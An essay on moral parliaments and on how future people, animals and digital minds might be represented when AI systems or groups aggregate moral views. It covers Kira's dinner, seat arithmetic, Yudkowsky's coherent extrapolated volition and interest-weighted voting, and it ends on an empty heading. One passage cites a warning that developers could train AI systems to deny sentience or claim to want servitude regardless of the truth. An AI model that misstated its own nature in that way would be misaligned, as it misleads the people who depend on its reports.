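# Representing future people, animals and digital minds in a moral parliament

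## How a moral parliament assigns shares, and who gets none

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when you are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable it seems, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Philosophers devised the procedure for one person's uncertainty. Related proposals divide charitable budgets in the same proportions, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the idea to whole populations. With a population, it is harder to settle who supplies the probabilities, because some of those the decision may affect cannot report views about ethics. People alive today can form such views and report them. People not yet born cannot report theirs, pigs have none to report, and minds running on computers, if any come to have interests, might or might not have views they can report.

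### Kira's dinner

A moral parliament is meant to address moral uncertainty, which Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare with everyday uncertainty about facts. Just as someone unsure whether it will rain is unsure what to wear, someone unsure whether eating meat is wrong is unsure what to have for dinner. Credences measure this uncertainty. A person's credence in an ethical theory is the probability they give to that theory being right.

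Their main example is a woman called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare counts only the welfare of people. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but treats clams as negligible. Animal Welfare counts all three. No Pork is a rule against ever eating pork. On the three welfare views only the best available meal is permissible, which gives this pattern:

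| View | Kira's credence | Meals the view allows |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | only the pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | only the linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | only the curry |
| No Pork | 20% | the linguine or the curry |

Kira could follow the theory she finds most probable and order the pie. But the result of that method depends on how finely she divides her theories. A person with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants at 9% each, would follow a theory of pure selfishness held at 10%. Kira could instead pick the meal most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine at 50%, but this ignores how much worse a mistake is on some views than on others. The most popular method in the literature, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies the value each theory gives an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the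 option with the highest total. Using it, Kira would probably order the curry. But this method needs a common scale for comparing a broken rule with a lost pleasure, and it can give extreme views too much influence. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate Kira's decisions even if she thought it almost certainly false.

The parliament is meant to avoid these problems. Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and worked on it with Toby Ord. Bostrom's 2009 post *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* described it publicly, as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. In a parliament of 100 seats, a theory gets one delegate for each percentage point of credence. The delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Each then casts one vote per motion. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting,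 in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so an option with ten votes out of 100 has a 10% chance.

Under ordinary majority rule, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Under proportional chances, even ten votes shift the odds, so a large bloc has a reason to offer concessions to a small one. Bostrom adds a deception, which Newberry and Ord keep. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes wins outright. Without this deception, Kira might have to act on an option that won the lottery even though nearly all her delegates opposed it. The deception works because the delegates are imaginary, so the theorist can stipulate what they believe. Members of a real assembly would soon notice it, and the assembly would then have to either hold the lottery or openly adopt the option with the most votes.

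Kira's parliament has 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. If they all voted for a meal they consider permissible, without bargaining, the pie would get 40 votes, the clam linguine at least 30 and the lentil curry at least 10, while the 20 No Pork delegates could choose either the linguine or the curry. If all 20 chose the linguine, it would beat the pie by 50 to 40, but if they all chose the curry, the pie would come first. Newberry and Ord expect bargaining to change the result, because 60 delegates want to draw votes away from the pie, the ten from Animal Welfare also want to draw them away from the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. They therefore consider the curry the most plausible outcome, though they grant that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict. This leaves a gap in the explanation, because the Vertebrate Welfare delegates see nothing wrong with clams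 and would give up a little by supporting the curry, the meal Kira would enjoy least. Other delegates would probably have to promise them a vote on another day.

Neither the pig nor the clam has a delegate. The 40 delegates from Vertebrate Welfare and Animal Welfare care about the pig's welfare. The 20 from No Pork also help the pig, but through a rule about what people may eat. The clam depends on the ten delegates from Animal Welfare. If Kira read a book that moved her 10% credence in Animal Welfare to Human Welfare, the clam would lose all its support, even though nothing about the clam had changed.

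Seats depend only on credence, not on how many animals a decision affects or how badly. A theory gets no extra delegates for implying that the stakes are enormous, which limits the insect theory's influence. The number of delegates who count pigs stays at 40 whether the motion concerns one pig or a billion. Stakes matter only in bargaining, when delegates give way on small matters in order to win on large ones. In Bostrom's illustration, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risks, the threats to humanity's survival.

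### From one conscience to a population

It isn't unfair that pigs have no delegates in Kira's parliament, because each theory's share reflects how probable she finds it, and a pig can't give her evidence about that. Her own interest in a good meal has no delegate either. It counts because the welfare theories give it weight.

With many people, the simplest way to set the shares is to average their credences:

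s(t) = (1/N) Σ c_i(t)

Here N is the number of people, c_i(t) is person i's credence in theory t, the sum runs over all N people, and s(t) is the theory's share of the seats. Suppose Kira eats with two friends, Ana and Ben. Ana is certain that only human welfare counts, and Ben gives Animal Welfare more credence than Kira does.

| | Human Welfare | Vertebrate Welfare | Animal Welfare | No Pork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
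| Kira | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ana | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

This extends the original model. As *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) points out, moral uncertainty concerns competing views within a single agent, and the theory of it does not directly address how to respond to other people's confidence. AI researchers have nevertheless applied it to groups. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) treats the credence in a theory as the proportion of a population that endorses it, and cites work going back to 2017 that also uses moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups. Counting endorsers and averaging credences give the same result only if everyone is certain. If 100 people each lean 60 to 40 towards the same theory, counting endorsers gives that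 theory every seat, while averaging credences gives it 60% of them.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) surveys ways of merging several people's probabilities for factual claims. When there are more than two possibilities, weighted averages are the only methods that meet two conditions: the group's probability for a claim depends only on the members' probabilities for that claim, and a unanimous group keeps its opinion. The formula above is the special case with equal weights. Dietrich and List defend such averaging as a fair representation of people's opinions, but not as a good way of tracking the truth, for which they prefer methods that multiply. The choice makes a large difference to the animals on the menu. A geometric average multiplies the three friends' credences and takes the cube root. Since Ana gives every view except Human Welfare zero, Human Welfare would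 get the whole parliament. If she gave the other views tiny credences instead, they would get some seats, but still fewer than under the equal-weight average.

The change in arithmetic also changes what a share means. Kira's 10% for Animal Welfare was her estimate of the chance that the view is right, while the friends' 13% is a compromise among three people who each get an equal say. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish these two operations and argue that combining people's judgements cannot replace moral reasoning about how to weigh them, but only makes that reasoning less visible. Once shares are justified on the grounds that everyone deserves a say, it is fair to ask why N is three and not four. But simply adding the pig does not work, because it has no credences to enter. The shares would add up to three quarters,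 and somebody would have to decide how to fill the rest of the parliament.

Opinion weighting sets shares by the moral views people hold. The main alternative, interest weighting, sets them by how much each being stands to gain or lose.

### Dividing a budget

A budget can be split, so it does not need a single winner. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend a rule of thumb called Proportionality, under which a person with x% credence in a theory should spend x% of her resources as that theory recommends. They note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to follow something like it.

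Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, works through the case of a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations, whom she can help by funding work against climate change. If she gives a million dollars, the proportional split is $600,000 and $400,000. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a very different answer. Suppose each theory rates a dollar to its favourite cause at five times a dollar to the other. If h is the percentage that goes to health, the total comes to

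0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

which rises with every extra point of h, so all the money goes to health. Future people do much better under the proportional rule. But they owe their $400,000 to one banker's state of mind. Had she been 5% confident in the second theory, they would have received $50,000, with the same climate ahead of them.

A literal split of the budget fails when its parts interfere with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor undecided between a view that favours creating happy people and a view on which having children is gravely wrong. Half her money goes to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the two cancel out, even though both views would have preferred buying malaria nets to achieving nothing. They propose treating each theory's representative as the owner of its share, free to spend it alone or make deals with the others.

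When a choice is indivisible, each representative holds a lottery ticket instead of money. In one of the paper's examples, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another as water rises. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest. Leaving both open saves six giraffes and 12 canaries, and half-blocking both kills all the animals. The decision maker is evenly split between Peter Singer's view, which gives all these animals the same status, and Shelly Kagan's, which gives a canary's life a quarter of the value of a giraffe's. Without a deal, a coin toss decides which shaft to block, which is worth 15 on average on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9. (The paper prints 16 and 8, which leads to the same choice.) Both representatives therefore agree to leave both shafts open. The canaries have no ticket of their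 own, and the value given to their lives depends on the theory.

When no deal is possible, one author finds it plausible to run the lottery for real, while another finds this wildly unattractive. So they leave open the option of doing whatever the lottery would most probably have selected.

### Beings with interests but no vote

Philosophers use the terms "moral agent" and "moral patient" to describe the difference between Kira and the pig. A moral agent can apply moral principles to its own decisions and is responsible for them. A moral patient has interests that matter for its own sake, whether or not it can hold moral views. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it seems clear that some beings are patients without being agents, while writers normally assume that every agent is also a patient.

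Philosophers have long disputed how much the difference should matter. Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, interprets Kant as holding that only beings able to apply impartial moral principles have an equal right to respect. Regan extends that right to moral patients, including at least all mentally normal mammals aged one year or older, a line he describes as deliberately conservative. A parliament that assigns seats by credence draws its boundary where Kant did, but its decisions need not follow his view. If every human member held Regan's view, animals without seats would still be safe from use as resources through indirect representation. This is the protection a being gets because someone with a share cares about it.

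Most people give infants the same high moral status as adults, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, but no country lets infants vote. Their exclusion is at least temporary, and nearly all of them live with adults who love them and can vote.

Like children, future people will come to hold moral views, but nobody can ask them about those views until long after the decision is made. They also have no parents in the electorate, except for the generation or two that today's voters expect to meet.

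Waiting does not help with animals, because most of them, perhaps all, will never hold a moral view. A hen may clearly show that she prefers straw to wire, and an observer can measure how strongly, but her preference is not a credence in an ethical theory, so it cannot be entered in the formula.

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and may be moral patients, are harder to place. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls them largely hypothetical for now. It says present AI systems are moral patients only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious. Future systems might be patients without moral views, like the hen, or might have both interests and moral views. They might even be agents without being patients, contrary to the usual assumption. *Artificial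 Persons* (2026) cites one philosopher who thinks complex preferences and goals may be enough for moral standing without consciousness, and another who argues that the core capacities for moral agency don't require consciousness.

Even if digital minds could state their credences, a survey of them might mostly collect the opinions of the companies that made them. Developers have reasons to play down the moral status of what they sell, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that they could train systems to express a preference for servitude or to deny being sentient, whatever the truth.

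### What someone must decide beforehand

Somebody has to make three choices before the averaging formula can produce a number, so the formula is less neutral than it looks. Seth Baum (2020) describes these choices in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of proposals to build AI that acts on the combined ethical views of society.

Standing concerns whose values are counted. In the formula, it determines which individuals are on the list from 1 to N. If a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, they have standing, but the people who live with the pollution do not. A robot on a factory farm that learns its values only from humans may continue the existing treatment of livestock, or treat them worse in situations where a farmhand would have felt some pity.

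The designer sets c_i(t) by measuring each individual's values. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving record and her questionnaire answers suggest opposite values, and either might reflect her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, which found annual rates from minus 6% to infinity. At minus 6% a later benefit counts for more than a present one, and at infinity it counts for nothing. An AI that took its concern for future generations from such data could end up anywhere between those extremes, depending on the method its designers chose. For beings nobody can survey or observe, Baum thinks the only option may be for a proxy to estimate their views on their behalf. Szabo and Modgil raise a related problem with asking people directly. The credences people report for simplified dilemmas may not suit a real emergency,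 when a rescue robot has no time to predict consequences well.

Aggregation covers the rest: the equal weights, the averaging and the voting rule. Equal weights look natural for adult humans but absurd if bacteria are included, because they would outvote everyone. Voting can cause problems even among humans. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament of three equal blocs can vote for A over B, B over C and C over A.

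Baum argues that designers must settle all three matters before the procedure starts. A voting body can reconsider its membership later, but only its existing members vote on the change. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A motion to seat the pig would go before Kira's 100 delegates, 40 of whom give the pig's welfare no weight. Handing the question to a machine doesn't avoid the problem, because its designers must first specify whom it should consult.

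The argument would be much weaker if every possible starting group, given enough time and intelligence, arrived at the same values. Some AI theorists expect superintelligent beings to converge in this way, but Baum replies that nobody can count on it beforehand. That reply is sound, and the argument seems right, though it shows only that somebody has to choose, not what they should choose. Baum and Slavkovik agree that these choices are moral and that a technical procedure can hide them but not remove them.

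Seth Baum goes further and suggests that they can matter more than the choice between consulting society and programming in a fixed ethical theory. He again uses the example of a self-driving car, which designers could program either to maximise welfare or to follow the combined values of everyone with standing. If future generations count, the car may well drive slowly and save fuel under either design.

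## Protection through the moral views of people who have seats

If the list from 1 to N contains only people alive today, the parliament can help a hen only through their moral views, which she cannot control. The averaging will seat some delegates who count her suffering only if enough of those people suspect that it matters. Those delegates must then want to use their influence for her rather than for something else, and the other delegates must be willing to make a deal.

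### Seventeen seats

Take a population of 100. Ninety people give a credence of 0.1 to a view that counts animals, and the other ten give it 0.8. The average is

(90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.17

so the view gets 17 of the 100 seats. More than half of those seats come from people who think the view is probably wrong. The other 83 seats go to views that ignore animals, and for simplicity their delegates act as one bloc.

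The blocs disagree about two motions, one to ban cages for hens and one on how to spend a tax surplus. The 17 delegates value winning on cages at 10 and winning on the surplus at 1. The 83 want to keep cages because they make eggs cheaper, but they value winning on cages at only 1 and winning on the surplus at 5. Each bloc uses its own scale, so a 5 for one need not match a 5 for the other. Voting is by proportional chances, so without a deal the 17 have a 17% chance of winning each motion.

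| | Value to the 17 | Value to the 83 |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.17 × (10 + 1) = 1.87 | 0.83 × (1 + 5) = 4.98 |
| Swap | 10 | 5 |

In the swap, all 100 delegates vote for the ban and then for the majority's plan for the surplus. Both blocs do better than without a deal, though the 83 gain only 0.02. The 17 give up their 17% chance of deciding the surplus, which is worth 0.85 to the 83. In return, the 83 give up their 83% chance of keeping cages, which is worth 0.83 to them.

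The full swap no longer benefits the 83 once they value cages at more than about 1.02. If they value them at 2, they can expect 0.83 × (2 + 5) = 5.81 without a deal, so they refuse a full swap that offers them 5. They could still accept a smaller deal in which the 17 give way on the surplus as before and 33 of the 83 vote for the ban, raising its chance to 50%. The 17 can then expect 5 and the 83 can expect 6. As many as 42 of the 83 could vote for the ban, giving it a 59% chance, and the 83 would still do better than without a deal. If the lottery were only a deception, as in Bostrom's proposal, and the majority actually decided, those 59 votes would pass the ban.

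Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) makes the general case for such deals: groups with different values that compete for power can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, the few who do could bargain for much better treatment of them, provided the majority has to give up little. They add that threats can ruin this kind of bargaining, and that a small ruling group might include nobody with these concerns. Under simple majority rule, the 17 would have nothing to offer in exchange.

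The hen, like the clam on Kira's menu, can lose support simply because people change their minds. If the ten enthusiasts came to give the view 0.1 like everyone else, the view would have ten seats. The other 90 delegates could then expect 5.4 without a deal, and would refuse the full swap even if cages were worth only 1 to them.

The hen's own delegates might even trade away her interests. If the majority valued cages at 60, the 17 could take full control of the surplus in exchange for letting the chance of a ban fall from 17% to 9%. That would be worth 1.9 to them, slightly more than the 1.87 they expect without a deal. The 83 would gain as well, and only the hens would lose. The delegates would have done nothing wrong by their own standards, because they represent a moral theory that gives weight to other things besides hens.

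### The case for a humans-only list

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that living humans are the right group to start with. His proposal also has to specify whose views count, though it is not a moral parliament. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. What a person would want under those conditions is their extrapolated volition, and the AI would work this out for every living human and nobody else. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so the firm preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%.

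He returned to the question in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas. He cites Bostrom's parliament to show how a minority can concentrate its influence on what it cares about most, so vegans would not need to seize control of the process to protect animals. He doubts that most people would get much out of hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should prevail. In the hen example, this would mean that the 83 place almost no value on cages.

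Yudkowsky's first reason for not including all mammals from the start is that the people who want to include them might be wrong about how much mammals matter. Including mammals could then fix in place a mistake that everyone would later regret. If those people are right, extrapolated humans will see it and act accordingly. The 2004 essay similarly suggests that the programmers begin with existing humans and let the extrapolated majority decide in the next round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

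This assumes that adding animals later would be easier than removing them. But in the same essay Yudkowsky says that a selfish majority might rewrite the process to include only themselves, which would make the animals' exclusion just as hard to reverse. Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects to the demand for certainty. If there is a real chance that a being can suffer, an action that might harm it is worse, other things equal, than one that cannot harm it, and Moret thinks that chance is enough to put the being on the list. Yudkowsky could answer that extrapolated humans would take the same chance into account, so the disagreement is about whether to trust them to do so.

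He also worries that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. He imagines animals outvoting humans and choosing a world where they rule as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals. Moret replies that the suffering animals would have votes too, and that the wish to escape unbearable pain is probably the strongest any being can have. This is less reassuring about humans, whose wishes might be weaker and would certainly be fewer. But the worry doesn't apply to a delegate who defends animals' welfare as people understand it now, because that delegate would not represent their extrapolated wishes.

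Yudkowsky's main argument is about fairness. Not everyone cares about animals, and he wants to avoid "a slap-fight over who gets to rule the world". He therefore argues that people who care about animals should use part of their own influence to protect them, as the 17 do when they give up the surplus. These people may think it more just for animals to have that protection from the start, without their giving up any of their own votes. But Alice, who does not care about animals, disagrees, and the programmers have no particular reason to listen to them rather than to her.

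He needs this argument because, as he admits, the other two would also justify leaving out most of humanity. The AI's builders could say that including other people might be a mistake, that other people's extrapolated wishes might contain some horror, and that if including everyone is right, the builders' own extrapolated wishes will bring it about. On his account, a stranger differs from a pig because the stranger can make trouble. Nonhuman mammals do not sponsor the project or permit it, and they do not get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world. Because they cannot withhold support, they are not part of the Schelling point (the arrangement people settle on because it stands out), which gives every living person an equal share.

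The builders have a reason here to make concessions, but it is a poor reason for equal shares. A commenter on Arbital points out that equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people whose cooperation the project most needs. If the aim is to stop people from defecting, the natural rule is to give each person just enough to keep them cooperating. Rich and powerful people would then get large shares, and a subsistence farmer would get almost nothing. The objection seems right, because if people get shares for their power to obstruct, those shares would be in proportion to their power.

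That power also does not explain who is on Yudkowsky's list. He includes very young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI, who, like pigs, cannot obstruct the project. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems to him worse than ignoring the dead. These living people will also be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if it ignored them, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. But pigs are alive and powerless too, and they will be present in that future unless someone decides otherwise. People not yet born will certainly be in it, and Moret would add them and other new beings as they come into existence. A humans-only list is simpler, but Moret notes that extrapolating a single person would be simpler still. Moret concludes that if leaving out powerless humans is unfair, so is leaving out animals.

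### When most of the members do not care

Yudkowsky recognized in 2004 that a humans-only list could be very bad for beings not on it. He asked what would happen if only 20% of people were nice. The other 80% would not vote to harm themselves, but they might pass a rule letting anyone with computing power create and torture innocent sentient beings. The rule would harm no voters except those who cared about the victims. He called this a real possibility but still declined to forbid it in advance. He thought programmers who wrote their own guarantees into the process would be taking over the world, though they would be free to refuse to switch the AI on.

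The Arbital entry describes a harder version, the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90% of extrapolated humanity would approve of owning artificial people as slaves. They would value being God-Emperors so much that the other 10% could not stop them, even by concentrating all their influence on this issue. This resembles the case where the majority values cages at 60.

To deal with this problem, Yudkowsky suggests letting the project's contributors check the result. The AI first extrapolates what everyone would want. It then does the same for the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets them accept or reject the first result but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again, this time discarding any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's wishes nor care about their welfare. The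 contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

The artificial people still have no vote at any stage. Their safety depends on the contributors, a smaller group of humans with seats. The filter may not help much, because it doesn't specify who counts as "other people". Someone who would consult every human but still keep hens in cages might well pass it.

Yudkowsky himself asks why the same safeguard would not let the project include animals. The AI could extrapolate the wishes of animals as well as humans, and the contributors could veto the result if the animals' wishes turned out to be monstrous, which would answer the worry about God-Emperors. He replies only that animals are not sponsoring the project or allowing it to pass, so the case for excluding them rests, once again, on their lack of power.

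### Only the chief executive, or only men

Moret tests this case by imagining an AI that extrapolated the values of only the chief executive of the company that built it, or of only men. Either arrangement might turn out well. The chief executive, for example, might care about everybody equally after enough thought. But nobody would choose either arrangement if all humans could be included, because the people left out would depend entirely on how much those included happened to care about them. Moret argues that animals and digital minds are in the same position when only humans are included.

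Yudkowsky's argument about fairness looks much worse when the list includes only men. Men who wanted to protect women would have to trade away their own votes to do it, and men who did not care would gain from the trade. Hardly anyone would call that fair to the women, or to the men who gave up their votes. The argument seems reasonable for animals only to someone who already thinks that animals have no claim of their own, which is what the two sides disagree about.

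The choice between representing one human and representing all of them matters less for the hen than for the humans. If the 100 people drew lots and the winner's credences filled the whole parliament, the view that counts animals would get ten seats nine times out of ten and 80 seats the rest of the time. Its average would be 17 seats, the same number it gets when everyone is included. Including more people makes the hen's protection more predictable but still doesn't give her a seat.

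Moret also thinks that exclusion is more dangerous for animals than it would be for women, because people tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and because of how humans have treated animals so far. Moret asks readers to imagine a world in which men tortured women on the scale on which humans make farmed animals suffer, and killed nearly all of them before adulthood. People in that world would have far more reason to fear a men-only list. Humans do treat animals this way, and Moret says they do it for the "almost negligible benefit of taste pleasure". The number of suffering beings could grow much larger, since digital minds may take few resources to copy, and populations of wild animals can go on suffering without anyone having to maintain them.

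It is hard to say how much factory farming reveals about what people would want if they knew more. A commenter on Tomasik's *CEV*, a critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, points out that the public that buys meat also passes laws against cruelty to animals, and does not see the suffering on farms. On that view, better-informed people would behave better. Moret accepts that nobody can be sure, and claims only that the record should make people more worried, which is hard to deny.

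If the benefit of eating factory-farmed meat were almost negligible, as the taste argument claims, a determined minority should be able to end factory farming by giving up little in return, as the 17 do when cages are worth 1, but this has not happened. Meat may matter more to most people than Moret allows, in which case indirect representation looks weak even in an ideal parliament. Or real politics may offer few ways to make such a trade, since voters cannot easily exchange their say over a tax surplus for a ban on cages. If so, a parliament might do a good deal better for animals than existing institutions have.

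### Asking members to admit new members

The members of a humans-only list can vote to extend it, as men did when they gave women the vote. Yudkowsky's suggestion about chimpanzees depends on the members being willing to do this.

The majority has a strong reason to refuse, because over time it would lose more by granting seats than by conceding a policy. In the earlier case, the 83 value cages at 2 and the surplus at 5. If they accepted a ban on cages and got nothing in return, they would lose 0.83 × 2 = 1.66 once. If they instead added 20 seats for hens, and the new delegates voted with the 17, the majority's share would fall from 83% to about 69%, and its expected value from 5.81 to 4.84. That loss of 0.97 is smaller, but it recurs with every similar pair of motions, so after two pairs the total exceeds the loss from the ban. Even members who would accept a ban might therefore vote against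 seats. Some of the 17 might too, since a person can care about animals' welfare without wanting animals' wishes to shape the future.

When electorates expanded, the people excluded from them had usually been pushing for the change. Forethought attributes much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to groups that advocated for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. Chickens can do none of this, and people could design digital minds that never complain. Votes for women are therefore weak evidence that humans would extend the vote to beings who cannot ask for it. As electorates expanded, factory farming grew from nothing in 1900 to killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Larger and richer populations explain part of that increase, but there is little sign that growing concern for excluded humans carried over to farmed animals.

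Moret also argues that if people had based the list on what seemed socially acceptable a few centuries ago, they would have left out many powerless humans whom almost everyone would now include. A humans-only list may seem natural today because it is socially acceptable, which is just as bad a reason now as it was then.

Tomasik also distrusts the list, because he considers any choice of minds arbitrary. He asks why it should include living humans but not animals, dead humans, people who might have been born, or even imaginary creatures that want to maximise suffering. Like Seth Baum, he thinks designers put their own values into the process wherever they draw the line. He expected that governments or companies building advanced AI would ignore Yudkowsky's proposal anyway and follow the values of whoever was in charge. He therefore advised people who care about wild animals to spread that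 concern among people who will hold power and the friends, philosophers and media who influence them.

In the parliament, that means raising people's credences before anyone counts them. If cages are worth 2 to the majority, the full swap becomes possible once the view that counts animals has about 29 seats, which it would have if 27 people instead of ten gave it a credence of 0.8. An AI might try to cancel the effects of such campaigning, but Tomasik doubts it could do so consistently. He says it would also have to correct for the number of Catholics, since their church's discouragement of birth control has produced more of them.

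Campaigners also need people to care about the right thing. According to a reply under Tomasik's essay, hundreds of organisations were preserving natural environments at the time, but almost none were devoted to the suffering of wild animals. A delegate for nature might vote to protect a forest without considering whether the animals in it have good lives. In 2013 and 2014 Tomasik became more sympathetic to the spirit of Yudkowsky's proposal. He still feared what humanity's extrapolated values might be, but he wrote that cooperation means accepting less than everything to avoid getting nothing.

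Moret makes a similar concession about the proposal to extrapolate every sentient being. People who strongly prefer a humans-only list might react so badly to it that animals ended up worse off. An AI that valued digital minds might also create great numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. Moret therefore claims only that there are strong reasons to include all sentient beings, and leaves open whether anyone should try it in practice.

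In *AI Alignment*, a later paper with Peter Singer, Yip Fai Tse and Soenke Ziesche, Moret defends the more modest principle that people should prevent harm to animals when doing so does not involve significant costs. If a cage ban costs the majority only 1, the principle would plausibly give hens the ban without requiring the 17 to give up anything in exchange. If the ban costs 2 or 5, the members would have to decide whether that cost is significant, and the hens' protection would again depend on their decision.

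## Giving seats in proportion to the interests at stake

If only humans get seats, the hens' representation depends on how many people care about them and what those people will give up for them. Interest weighting would give the hens their own seats because the decision affects them, whether or not anyone cares about them. Political philosophers developed the idea to settle which people should vote on which questions, and some have since extended it to beings who cannot vote.

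### Everyone the decision affects

Before a group can vote, somebody has to decide who belongs to it. Philosophers call this the boundary problem, and *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius, 2018) illustrates it with an imaginary referendum. The US government can test a nuclear weapon over Nevada, where the fallout would kill Americans, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. US citizens vote, and most choose the border. If the right voters are the citizens of the state that holds the vote, Mexicans have no grounds for complaint.

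Arrhenius prefers the all-affected principle, under which the people a decision relevantly affects should have influence over it according to how much it affects them. He quotes the philosopher Robert Goodin's shorter version, "all affected interests should have a say". Because Goodin refers to interests rather than citizens, his version is easy to extend to animals such as pigs.

Arrhenius works out whom a decision affects by comparing the options with each other. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to group X and −10 to group Y, while another is worth 5 to X and 0 to Y. The political theorist David Miller objected that only the first policy affects Y, so nobody could decide who gets a vote before knowing the result. Arrhenius replies that Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins.

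Robert Nozick thought the principle absurd. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that influence comes in many kinds. The woman can have a veto, while the suitors have only the right to plead their case. Nozick's other example is Thidwick, a moose in a children's book who wants to cross a lake to find more food. Nozick asks whether Thidwick must stay if the animals living in his antlers vote against crossing. Arrhenius doesn't find this so absurd. If the animals are conscious and mentally competent, and their lives depend on staying while Thidwick only wants better grazing, he thinks they should perhaps have a veto as well as a vote.

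A man may be so disgusted by his neighbour's books that his well-being suffers, but Arrhenius thinks this "nosy preference" should give him no power over what the neighbour reads. The principle therefore needs a theory of which effects are relevant, and Arrhenius admits he has not supplied one.

### Votes that grow with the stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose a more exact rule: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A stake is the difference the decision makes to someone's interests, and strong feelings alone do not add to it. The rule supports one person, one vote when everyone has about the same amount at stake, as in a national election. When only one person has a stake, as in what she believes or where she lives, she should decide alone.

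They also prove a small theorem about voting. Suppose that, for each pair of options, each voter's weight equals the difference in how well the two options serve that voter's interests. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with more weight behind it always serves voters' interests better in total, so majorities cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Suppose Kira, Ana and Ben have to share one dish, and the numbers show how much each would enjoy it.

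| | Pork pie | Clam linguine | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kira | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ana | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 6 |

When each voter has one vote, the result is a cycle in which the pie beats the linguine, the linguine beats the curry and the curry beats the pie, each by two votes to one. When votes are weighted by stakes, the pie beats the linguine by 5 to 2 and the curry by 10 to 2, and the linguine beats the curry by 10 to 5. This removes the cycle and ranks the dishes in the same order as their totals.

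If the pig gets a vote and has 20 units at stake in whether the friends order pork, the linguine beats the pie by 22 to 5. The pig has nothing at stake between the linguine and the curry, so it has no vote there and the result stays at 10 to 5. In Kira's parliament, by contrast, 60 delegates opposed pork only because of what Kira believed.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for those who, like the pig, can't vote. They think their principle rests on a more basic one, that everyone's interests should be represented in proportion to their stakes. People who can represent themselves should do so, because this respects their autonomy. A trustee takes over whatever share of power an individual is not competent to use. Those who need a trustee include children, future generations and some people with cognitive disabilities, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that animals could also be included.

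Their choice of trustee weakens the protection. They want the whole electorate to represent future generations, partly because most voters have or may have descendants, and because it would be insulting to assume that the others don't care. But if the electorate casts future people's votes as well as its own, future people again rely on indirect representation. Hens would do even worse, since voters have no descendants among them.

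### An objection from people not yet born

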